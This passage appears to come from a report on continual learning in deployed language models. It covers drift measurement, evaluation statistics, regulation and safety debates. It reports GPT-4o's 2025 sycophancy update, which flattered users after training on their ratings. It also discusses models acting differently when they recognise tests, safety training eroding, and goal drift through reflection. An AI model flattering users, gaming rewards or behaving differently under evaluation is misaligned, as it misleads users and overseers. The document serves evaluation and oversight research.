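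Other failures, like the insecure code that CodeBot's users might accept, can stay hidden for months. If a security hole takes three months to find, Cursor could release over 400 newer versions of its model in that time. An edit also stays in the codebase if nobody reads it, so a measure of how many edits stay could rise just because programmers check them less.

A smaller project shows how badly user feedback can fail when people don't judge carefully. *Can You Infinitely Learn with Online RL?*, by Dantuluri, describes a model that guesses where a photograph was taken. It showed real users ten candidate locations, asked them to pick the closest, and learned from their choices. More than 65% clicked the first one regardless of its accuracy, so most clicks contained no information about the answer. Training increased the model's average error by 17%, from 2,464 to 2,878 kilometres. Always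 choosing the best of the ten candidates would have cut it to 1,276 kilometres.

### Learning from measured outcomes

Feedback is more reliable when a system can measure the result. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes LEAP, which predicts how fast a machine-learning job will run on different hardware and helps decide where to run it. LEAP retrains every night on a 30-day window of roughly 750,000 job attempts, holding out the latest day for testing. Like Composer, it learns from data it helped produce, since each job it places becomes an example. That example records the job's actual speed, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. LEAP still can't observe how fast the job would have run on the hardware it didn't choose.

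Factories retrain models in similar cycles, with tighter control over what the models can try. *Event-Driven ML Pipeline Orchestration for Manufacturing* (2026) describes a system with two models for each product on each production line. One simulates the manufacturing process. The other learns to recommend machine settings inside that simulation, so it makes its early mistakes there. Training takes 30 to 60 minutes for the simulator and one to two hours for the control model, and each must then pass a 10- to 20-minute test on past data. A full update therefore takes roughly two to four hours, about as long as one of Cursor's cycles.

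The factories also retrain when specific conditions are met, rather than as often as possible. In *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026), software checks each plant once a week and starts training if performance has dropped, equipment has changed or enough new data have arrived. It also compares incoming sensor readings with the training data to detect distribution shift. These systems have a product specification as a fixed standard for good output, whereas Composer has no fixed standard because what programmers want varies and may change as they get used to the agent.

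### What Cursor has not published

Cursor has not reported how Composer's behaviour changed over hundreds of releases, how many versions failed the regression tests, or how a late version compares with a fixed early one. The last comparison matters because each release can pass its tests while making the model slightly worse. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, chance alone typically moves a score near 60% by about 2 points. A loss of 0.01 points per release would therefore go unnoticed from one version to the next, but 1,750 such releases would lower the score by 17.5 points.

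Keeping old versions for this purpose would be cheap. Dzhulgakov puts the size of a full copy of the weights at about one terabyte, so a monthly copy would take 12 terabytes a year. (LEAP also saves a fixed copy of each night's model, but deletes it after a limited time.)

It is also unclear whether each release goes through any safety tests. CursorBench, the only named part of the gate, measures coding. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes its tasks as having short, ambiguous prompts and often requiring changes to hundreds of lines across many files. A model could do well on these tasks even if retraining had made it more willing to write malware. There is time for a safety test in each cycle, because the 200-request test that Guo and colleagues used takes about five minutes, or under 2% of a five-hour cycle.

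Testing would become harder if Composer were split into several models. Jackson and colleagues were exploring versions for particular organisations and kinds of work, and each version would then drift separately.

### From Composer to Grok

Cursor kept changing its training methods after March. In a session with hundreds of tool calls, one bad call barely affects the final reward. So for Composer 2.5, according to the website i-SCOOP, Cursor inserted a written hint where the model went wrong, such as a reminder of which tools exist. It then trained the model to respond without the hint as it did with the hint. In *Scaling up Continual Learning*, a talk on learning from production use, Malde (2026) discusses a similar technique and says divergence and hint leakage are problems in long sessions.

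Grok, the model family of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has since replaced Composer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.5, trained alongside Cursor, on July 8. On the same day, Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) recorded that Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 had disappeared from Cursor's documentation. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), and the product became Grok Build at the end of November (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

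The new models still learn from users, but apparently in a more conventional way. Cursor says Grok 4.5's training included trillions of tokens from developers' work with agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a larger base model, a longer reinforcement learning run on tasks that take many hours, and a model card that covers safeguard evaluations. It doesn't mention real-time RL. Cursor may still be updating a model from live use without saying so, but its latest announcements describe named versions that it trains, tests and then releases.

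## Ways to measure behavioural drift

Two episodes with OpenAI's models show how comparing a model before and after an update can mislead. In 2023, outside researchers reported a sharp drop in ability that was largely a change in how the model tended to respond. In 2025, an update that did well in the company's own tests made the model worse for users.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On 500 questions such as "Is 17077 prime?", GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of its answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. The share of 100 sensitive questions it answered fell from 21% to 5%, and the success rate of a popular jailbreak prompt fell from 78% to 31%.

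Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology) that all 500 numbers were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Both versions usually skipped the divisions, even when they wrote out the steps. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on primes and 50% on an equal mix of primes and composites. If it switches to always answering "composite", its score on primes falls to 0% and its score on the mix stays at 50%, although it is no worse at arithmetic.

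Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. The two sets of composites may not be equally hard, because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30, which a model can often spot from the last digit. The programming result, however, reversed. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70%. (With 50 problems, that is nine more correct answers, which could still be chance.)

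Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model gets its capabilities from pretraining, while later fine-tuning mostly changes whether it displays them. A loss of capability and a change in behaviour can both harm users. A product that ran GPT-4's code directly would have broken in June, however good the code was. It therefore helps to score each answer twice, once exactly as written and once after removing differences in format. James Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

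### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before release. Offline tests, which included mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

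More users in the A/B test would probably not have helped. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and the A/B test also counted such ratings, so a model that had learned to please raters would do well on both. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone caused the problem together. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good.

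### Tracking models from outside

Both episodes involved versions that OpenAI had deliberately replaced. Outsiders can also check whether a provider has changed a model without saying so. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models, over more than four months. They recorded the log probabilities of the likeliest first tokens. These fluctuate slightly even in an unchanged model, so they averaged them over 24 requests and compared neighbouring averages:

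$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here n is the number of tokens, and the two averages for token i come from successive windows. A change counted only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The method found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Checking one endpoint every hour costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In controlled tests, the method could detect a single step of full fine-tuning, but small LoRA updates were much harder to detect.

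Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore use prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. If an update raises one token's raw score by Δ, the model picks that token over the other with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

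where T is the temperature, a setting for how randomly the model picks tokens. With Δ = 0.05, the probability is 51% at a temperature of 1 but 99.3% at 0.01, so three answers to each of five such prompts are usually enough. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One matched a public changelog, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

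These methods are well suited to checking whether a model is frozen as promised. Used on the learning CodeBot, they could flag every update without showing whether it mattered.

### Same weights, different answers

Neither method can distinguish new weights from a change in the hardware or software that runs them. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded Claude's answers. According to InfoQ (2025), one fault sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another, a compiler bug, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

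In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained about its quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three changes in the product around the model, including a lower default reasoning effort. The model's weights did not change. Each change to the product reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic says its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

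A developer who has kept the January weights can run them on today's service to separate drift caused by serving from drift caused by learning. Suppose the January weights refused 95% of harmful requests in January and refuse 93% on today's service, while the June weights refuse 90% on the same service. Serving then accounts for two points of the drop and learning for three. The choice of server alone can make a difference of this size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that scores for one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

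### How many prompts a small change takes

Suppose CodeBot refuses a share p = 0.95 of harmful requests. If evaluators test it on n independent prompts, the measured rate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose CodeBot refuses 95% of harmful requests. A test with 1,000 prompts estimates that rate with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. If each update lowers the true rate by 0.05 points, the test will not reliably distinguish one version from the next, but after 100 updates CodeBot will refuse only 90% of harmful requests.

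Detecting a single step means comparing two measured rates, each with its own error. For a difference of 0.0005 to equal two standard errors, each version needs

$$n = \frac{4\times 2\times 0.95\times 0.05}{0.0005^2} \approx 1.5\text{ million}$$

independent prompts. Even then, evaluators would miss the change about half the time. Kaplan uses 2.8 standard errors, which gives an 80% chance of detection and would take about 3 million prompts here.

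The full drop from 95% to 90% reaches two standard errors with only about 220 prompts per version. Slow drift is therefore much easier to detect against a fixed reference, such as the January version. Comparing each version with the previous one reveals sudden damage and shows which update caused it.

Testing the versions in between can also reveal slow drift. If engineers test each version on 1,000 prompts and fit a straight line through the scores, a steady loss of 0.05 points per update reaches two standard errors after 21 versions, when the total loss is only 1 point. This works best when updates keep moving the score in the same direction, because random drift doesn't follow a line. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of one, 100 independent tests will almost certainly produce at least one.

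Giving both versions the same prompts can save a lot of work. If a share b of the prompts changes from refusal to compliance and a share c changes the other way, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

so only the prompts on which the versions disagree add much noise. The table gives the number of prompts that makes a loss of 0.05 points equal to two standard errors:

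| Prompts on which the versions disagree | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 9.5% (as if the answers were unrelated) | 1.5 million |
| 2.8% | 450,000 |
| 1% | 160,000 |
| 0.15% | 24,000 |

Some disagreement between answers comes from randomness in how a model picks its words. When Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the same opinion questions, the two sets of answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces this noise.

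Rewording a question adds less information than writing a new one. Kaplan uses 30 questions with six wordings each. If answers to different wordings of a question have a correlation of 0.5, those 180 prompts provide as much information as about 51 independent ones (180/(1 + 5 × 0.5)). Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

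### Testing the test

Kaplan also checks the measuring method before relying on it. Each model answers every question twice, and the two runs should differ only by chance. For questions about self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference included zero for 38 of 40 model versions, as expected.

The next check was whether the method could detect a known change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The test measured how often the models declined resources, access or autonomy that their task didn't require. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with a model trained only on correct advice:

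| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama (no reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

When Qwen reasoned before answering, most of the change disappeared from its answers. The test could reliably detect a change of about 3 points with reasoning on, so low precision can't explain this. An evaluator who tested the 75% version only with reasoning on would conclude that its behaviour hadn't changed. If the operator later reduced reasoning to save money, the changed behaviour could appear without any new training. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off.

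The test for harmful requests had only 35 questions and was much less precise. In the comparisons Kaplan reports, the smallest change it could reliably detect ranged from 11 to 23 points. A finding of "no significant change" on such a test means little unless the evaluator also reports how large a change the test could have missed.

### Tests that wear out

A fixed test set becomes less trustworthy when engineers keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose 100 candidate updates all have a true refusal rate of 95%. On 1,000 prompts, the best of them will score about 96.7% by luck, if their chance errors are independent. If engineers release that one and repeat the process, they partly select for luck on those prompts, so the score can stay high while the true rate falls.

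New prompts avoid this problem, but scores on them can't be compared with January's scores on the old prompts. If engineers saved a checkpoint in January, they can run both it and the current version on the new prompts and compare the results prompt by prompt.

A model that learns from use can also learn from tests, as both Chan and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warn. If evaluators send CodeBot 1,000 harmful requests through ordinary accounts, those sessions may become training data the same night. Over time, CodeBot might learn to be careful only with formal, systematic questions like the evaluators'. The developer can prevent this by testing a copy that cannot update and keeping the test sessions out of the training data. Outside evaluators who use the public service need the developer's cooperation to do this.

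A frozen copy of a model can still recognise a test and behave differently. Kaplan had two models rate how much each question looked like a test. Drift was no smaller on the most test-like questions than on the others, but Kaplan doesn't rule out that recognising a test has an effect.

### Tests without an answer key

An answer key goes out of date when right answers change, as they do when a library renames its functions. Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking whether related inputs get suitably related answers. In the simplest case, the evaluator picks a change f that shouldn't matter and checks that

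$$M(f(x)) = M(x)$$

for each input x and model M. Chan's example is a self-driving car, which should respect traffic laws in the same way by day and by night. The laws may be different in 2030, but this requirement will still hold. Similarly, CodeBot should report a security hole whether a variable is called "password" or "pw", whichever library the program uses.

However, a model can be consistent without being correct. A model that complied with every harmful request would be perfectly consistent across rewordings. Similarly, the product of two whole numbers greater than 1 is never prime, so a metamorphic test could multiply two such numbers and check that the model calls the result composite. The March version of GPT-4 would often have failed this test and the June version would nearly always have passed, although neither did the arithmetic. Chan notes that metamorphic testing has yet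 to be tried in continual learning and is unlikely to be enough by itself.

### Monitoring small personal models

Measuring how far a model's output probabilities have moved also requires no answer key. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, tested this on three models of about a billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. They trained one adapter per model on three tasks in a row: classifying central-bank statements, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. They used 500 examples per task and no replay.

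After each task, they ran the model on a fixed reference set that they never used for training, and measured the average KL divergence of its next-token probabilities from the original model's. (Shenfeld and colleagues used the same kind of measure on the new task's questions.) The table shows the average accuracy on all three tasks, followed by this divergence:

| Model | After central-bank task | After science | After arithmetic |
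|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 52%, 3.02 | 44%, 3.68 | 32%, 8.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.66 | 49%, 3.80 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 52%, 0.47 | 61%, 0.37 | 59%, 3.27 |

After the first task, the three models were about equally accurate, but Gemma had diverged six times as far as the others. Gemma's accuracy then fell with each task, so its early divergence looks like a warning. But Qwen's divergence rose almost ninefold during the arithmetic training while its accuracy fell by only 2 points, so any threshold low enough to flag Gemma after the first task would also have flagged Qwen at the end.

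Across 18 checkpoints from two task orders, divergence and accuracy correlated at −0.68. The correlation was −0.85 in the original order and −0.29 in the reverse order, and the latter could easily be chance. One possible reason is that the training answers were bare letters and numbers. A model that stops writing an introduction before its answer will have very different next-token probabilities, even if the answer is the same. Paula and colleagues consider divergence useful for describing drift, but not yet reliable enough to decide when to stop training or restore an older version.

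### Drift limits, logs and triggers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that regulators limit how far a deployed model may move from the version that evaluators tested, with automatic re-evaluation if it goes too far. The difficulty is choosing the distance. A result called Pinsker's inequality gives one option a precise meaning. If the KL divergence between the new and old models' complete answers averages δ over a set of prompts, the rate of any behaviour on those prompts can have changed by at most

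$$\sqrt{\delta/2}$$

To guarantee that refusals change by no more than 1 percentage point, δ must be at most 0.0002. The smallest divergence in Paula and colleagues' table is 0.37, for the next token alone, which would allow a change of up to 43 points. A limit strict enough to give a useful guarantee would therefore block most useful learning if it applied to every kind of prompt. It makes more sense to apply a strict limit only to prompts whose answers should not change, such as clearly harmful requests, and a looser one elsewhere as a warning. Neither limit would have detected the flattery in GPT-4o unless the prompts included conversations that invite flattery.

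The limit also has to apply to the total change, not to each update. Even then, small losses can add up if every re-evaluation sets a new reference. A model whose refusal rate falls 2 points before each re-evaluation, and which passes each time, will have lost 10 points after five rounds, so evaluators also need a fixed minimum refusal rate.

Update logs, another of the Initiative's proposals, would record what a model learned and when. Together with saved checkpoints, they would make sudden damage easy to trace. If one of 100 updates removed a behaviour, engineers can test the middle version, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and keep halving until they find the update, which takes seven tests. They can then use its log entry to identify the data to examine. Gradual drift does not come from a single update, however, and keeping detailed logs raises the same privacy problem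 as replay.

Re-evaluation can start after a set time, a set number of updates, a measured amount of drift or a reported incident. A drift trigger responds only to changes in the behaviours someone chose to measure, so it makes sense to combine it with a fixed schedule. Even with a full evaluation every month, a model updated every five hours would go through more than 140 versions between tests.

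### Changes approved in advance

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device, it can also authorise a plan for changing the device's software later, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, the maker of software that reads chest X-rays might plan to retrain it for new scanners and release each version only if it still detects at least a stated share of tumours.

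In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to compare the device after each change with the original, and to consider the combined effect of all the changes. This addresses both slow drift and the kind of interaction that OpenAI suspects in GPT-4o. Plans can include automatic updates, but the agency recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A change such as learning from whatever programmers accept would be hard to fit into such a plan.

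The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. Article 15 also requires developers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation, which is the feedback loop that performative prediction describes.

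A general coding assistant like CodeBot would not normally count as a medical device or a high-risk system, so neither procedure would apply to it. The AI Act sets no numerical limit on drift. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, including hiring and credit, the provider does its own conformity assessment, so the same company decides which changes to plan for and checks whether they are acceptable.

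## Whether learning in deployment is only more fine-tuning

Some people who work on continual learning think that learning in deployment is just more rounds of fine-tuning. If so, developers can mostly study it with the methods they already have. Others think it is a new situation, in which results about finished models may no longer apply. The two sides agree on most of the facts, but they often have different systems in mind and are partly answering different questions.

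### One more round of training

A weight update works the same way before and after release. When CodeBot trains on the suggestions that programmers accepted today, the software still computes a gradient at the current checkpoint and takes a small step. Starting from an existing checkpoint isn't new, since a chat model goes through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before release, and each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint. Training on the model's own output isn't new either, since reinforcement learning does that before release.

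The developer can also keep its usual release process, in which it trains a copy of the model, tests it, gives it a version number and moves users over to it. In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay imagines the time between releases shrinking from 50 days to a day or an hour, and argues that in the limit this is "functionally identical to continual learning". Conversely, if a system collected each hour's lessons in a buffer, trained them into a copy of itself and then swapped the copy in, most people would call that continual learning, even though every copy would be an ordinary fine-tuned checkpoint.

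*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* uses a different boundary. It describes a company that collects successful coding sessions and adds them to the training of a new model every month. The essay accepts that this might produce very powerful coding agents but does not count it as continual learning. However, an example with monthly updates doesn't really answer HunterJay's point about hourly releases.

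Forgetting may also be a smaller obstacle than it looks. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites recent arguments that networks often still contain knowledge they seem to have lost. Stephanie Chan's 2026 talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* presents results on a related idea, that a model may make more targeted weight changes if it can infer its current task from the context. For instance, if CodeBot can infer that it is reading Rust, an update might leave its Python ability mostly unchanged.

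### Notes instead of weights

HunterJay mainly argues that most jobs won't need weight updates. The model would keep short memories in its context and longer documentation on disk. If a task needs 500,000 tokens of a 1-million-token context window, the other 500,000 can hold memories. Ten tasks a day that each add 1,000 tokens would fill that space in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which takes over the notes and compresses them. If the model added only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

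Today's models aren't very good at writing such notes, but HunterJay thinks developers could train them to write better ones. A model would finish a task and write its notes, and fresh copies would then attempt other tasks with those notes in context. The reward would depend on how well the copies did, with a penalty for long notes. About 10% of the later tasks would be unrelated to the first, so that the model also learned when to ignore the notes. HunterJay calls this a sketch and has not tested it.

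Several people quoted in *Perspectives on continual learning* (2026) expect text to be enough. Dean Ball describes how Claude Opus 4.6 looked through old projects and found that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step, the kind of detail an engineer would remember after months in a job. Zvi Mowshowitz objects to custom weights on practical grounds, because base models improve every few months and a company that has trained its own lessons into one must either repeat that training or stay on an older model. So far, the leading laboratories have kept their products' weights frozen and made the memory increasingly elaborate.

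Steven Byrnes disagrees in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), because notes can store information without giving a model new concepts. He imagines training a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books, because it has a fixed number of layers in which to make sense of the text before it produces each token, and understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrix multiplication. A student would come to understand the same books by spending weeks changing the "weights" in her brain.

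A commenter replied that the model could write itself a good explanation of matrices, which would make the next step easier. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, so the model's notes would only be more of the same. The commenter still thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, but nobody had run the experiment at the time.

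HunterJay and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to. HunterJay expects notes to hold the facts of a particular job, such as answering a company's phones, and expects gains in general intelligence to come from the next base model. Byrnes is thinking of a 15-year-old who spends 20 years becoming a world expert. It is unclear how many jobs require learning like the 15-year-old's.

### Losing the last word

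Safety training usually comes near the end of a model's training, so it can correct habits from earlier stages, and no ordinary training follows to undo the correction. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third essay in a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, calls this a last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning removes it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes the related point that the same weights hold a model's abilities and its safety training, so updates meant for one can change the other.

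Developers can also lose the benefit of what they left out. If they filter dangerous material from the pretraining data, a model that learns in use can acquire it later. A company that offers fine-tuning can at least scan a customer's whole dataset, whereas a malicious user could feed a learning model one harmless-looking piece at a time. (A respondent to the survey in *Perspectives on continual learning* objected that filtering already matters less now that many agents can search the web.)

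Before release, developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. The essay argues that in deployment, the model is in effect training to do well at whatever job it has. It compares this to the way work can change people. Someone who bills by the hour may become less honest about time, and a negotiator may become more manipulative. Supporters of the continuity view could reply that nobody has read the trillions of tokens in a pretraining set either, but a developer can test how that text affected the model before anyone uses it.

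In *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, Samuel Knoche describes how safety training could fail without the model forgetting it. A refusal depends on how the model classifies a request. If learning changes what the model classifies as deception or harm, the old rule may remain but no longer cover the request. CodeBot might still refuse to write malware but come to classify a program that records keystrokes as an ordinary debugging tool.

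The LessWrong essay adds that a model might change its own values by thinking. An agent that reflects on conflicting goals may start to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler one, as a person might move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. Without memory, the agent loses such a conclusion when the chat ends. An agent that keeps learning could store it, and if copies share memories or weight updates, they could all inherit it. In the survey, eight of nine respondents expected continually learning agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to cause significant goal drift in early transformative agents. These samples are tiny, and the argument about reflection is still mostly conceptual.

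Chan emphasises cost, describing RL-based post-training in her slides as too large and expensive for developers to do repeatedly, and current evaluations as too expensive to run continually. The first claim now looks too strong, because Cursor repeated reinforcement learning on a large model every few hours. But Cursor was rewarding good coding, and nobody has shown that a company could redo a full programme of safety training that often.

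### Sutton's objection to both sides

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, says in the Sequoia Capital podcast that "all learning is continual." He rejects the idea that learning comes in stages and thinks it odd that the field needs a special name for continual learning. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argues that the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee becomes useful by learning about particular colleagues and clients, and in a continual learner that knowledge would go straight into the weights.

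On this view, researchers have been studying the wrong object. Sutton told Patel that language models are "not a good way to do science" because nobody knows exactly what they were trained on. When a model solves a new problem, it is hard to tell whether it generalised or had been trained on something similar. He also argues that gradient descent finds a solution to the training problems but does nothing to make that solution generalise well, so researchers adjust their methods until the results look good. If he is right, a model that keeps learning has a problem that a frozen one doesn't, because there may be nobody to make those adjustments after each update. *Rich Sutton's New Path for AI* (2024), from Amii, the Alberta research institute where he is an adviser, quotes him complaining that the field concentrates on "what they can do instead of noticing what they can't do".

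His objection about unknown data applies less to Pythia and OLMo, whose training data are public. Patel also asked why a language model couldn't serve as the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that it could in principle, but that methods built on human knowledge have always eventually lost to ones that learn from experience and computation. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's essay *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model in it doesn't change.

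Sutton also sees a problem with digital agents learning through copies of themselves. An agent could send out copies to learn different things and then combine the results, which would save each new agent from starting over. But a copy might change so much that the original can't absorb what the copy learned, or it might bring back something that corrupts the original.

### Three separate questions

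The dispute is about whether each update is the same kind of step as in fine-tuning, whether findings from a few updates still hold after thousands, and whether anyone can test each version before people use it. Weight updates are the same kind of step, at least in systems that learn by gradient descent, but that doesn't answer the other two questions.

In the worked example of performative prediction, the same retraining rule converges under weak feedback and diverges under strong feedback, so long-run behavior must be studied separately. Short runs can mislead in real experiments too. In TiC-LM, forgetting was negligible over ten monthly updates but substantial after 113.

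Byrnes goes further and argues that the only practical way to know what millions of steps of a learning algorithm will produce is to run them. That is plausible for all that a learner comes to know, but a single number, such as loss, can be much easier to forecast. The fitted loss laws predict loss quite well when the training data changes once, without anyone running the rest of the training.

Whether anyone can test each version depends on time and numbers. If there are N copies, each copy changes every Δ minutes, and a test takes T minutes, then testing every version means running

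$$\frac{N\,T}{\Delta}$$

tests at once. The learning rule doesn't appear in this formula. An assistant that only adds notes to a file takes no gradient steps at all, but if a million users each have one, it is just as hard to test.

### Three versions of CodeBot

Chan asks how many models there will be, how often they will update and how large the updates will be. She imagines every Fortune 500 company having a model that learns about its business every minute, or half of all adults having a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives. The first scenario alone would produce 720,000 new versions a day. The next table compares three imaginary versions of CodeBot:

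| | Quarterly release | Release every five hours | Personal model updated every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates a year | 4 | About 1,750 | 525,600 for each copy |
| Who chooses the data | Developer, with months to inspect them | Users produce them, software filters and scores them | Whatever one user happens to do |
| Test before use | Full evaluation | Short automatic tests | None that takes longer than a minute |
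| Bound on change | Developer can reject a release that has moved too far | Each step must pass, but the total can grow unless engineers also compare with a fixed version | None unless the design includes one |
| Copies | 1 | 1 | 1 million |
| Five-minute checks running at once | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | 5 million |
| Two-week evaluations running at once | Fewer than 1 | 67 | 20 billion |

The quarterly CodeBot fits the continuity view well, and the personal one fits the view that something new has happened. The five-hourly CodeBot is harder to classify. A developer could easily run a five-minute safety check on every version, but by the time outside experts finished a two-week evaluation, the model they tested would be about 67 versions out of date.

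The five assumptions behind frozen models also fail at different points:

- The assumption of a fixed dataset starts to fail once CodeBot trains on logs of its own use, even at quarterly intervals. The developer can still freeze and inspect each quarter's data, but an earlier CodeBot helped to produce them. At five hours there is little time for people to look, and at one minute there is no dataset to inspect.
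- A known end to training depends on how often the developer starts again. If it pretrains a new base model every year, the quarterly CodeBot is never more than four updates from a fresh start, while the five-hourly one may be 1,750 away. Each five-hour run ends, but the series doesn't. The personal model has no natural stopping point at either level, and starting again would erase what it knows about its user.
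- More frequent updates can actually help test data resemble the data in use. This morning's logs are a better guide to this afternoon's requests than January's logs are to March's, as long as the new version doesn't change what users do. For the personal model, one user produces too little data for a good test.
- Checkpoints lie on one path until copies start to learn separately. Speed has nothing to do with this, since quarterly adapters for different customers would also create separate paths. In the five-hourly system there is one path, but nobody can call a checkpoint "halfway".
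- People use the same model that evaluators tested until an update arrives before the test is finished. The quarterly CodeBot passes even with a long evaluation. The five-hourly one passes for short tests only, and the personal one fails for any test longer than a minute.

Cost could prevent the personal version from becoming common. Knoche points out that providers save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once, which they can't do if each user has different weights. He expects early uses to involve updates shared by many people, or companies that would pay for their own model because it saves expensive staff time.

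According to the LessWrong essay, companies are also somewhat unlikely to offer the public a system whose updates are both opaque and unbounded. They might use one internally and release frozen snapshots as often as they can evaluate them. Customers would then get something like the quarterly CodeBot, while the developer's staff would work with a system that changes much faster than outsiders can test it.

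### Safety training that never stops

Continual learning could also let developers repeat safety training after release. A developer that discovers a bad habit in a released frozen model often adds an instruction to the system prompt and waits for the next version. A model that keeps training could learn the correction within a day. The LessWrong essay suggests a small amount of character training, which teaches a model to behave like a particular kind of assistant, before each daily redeployment, so safety training would come last in every cycle.

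This answers the argument about the last word for a model that the developer updates centrally, provided the repeated training keeps working. It helps much less with a million personal models that change every minute. The essay itself expresses doubt that a method that teaches new skills efficiently will teach good behaviour equally well.

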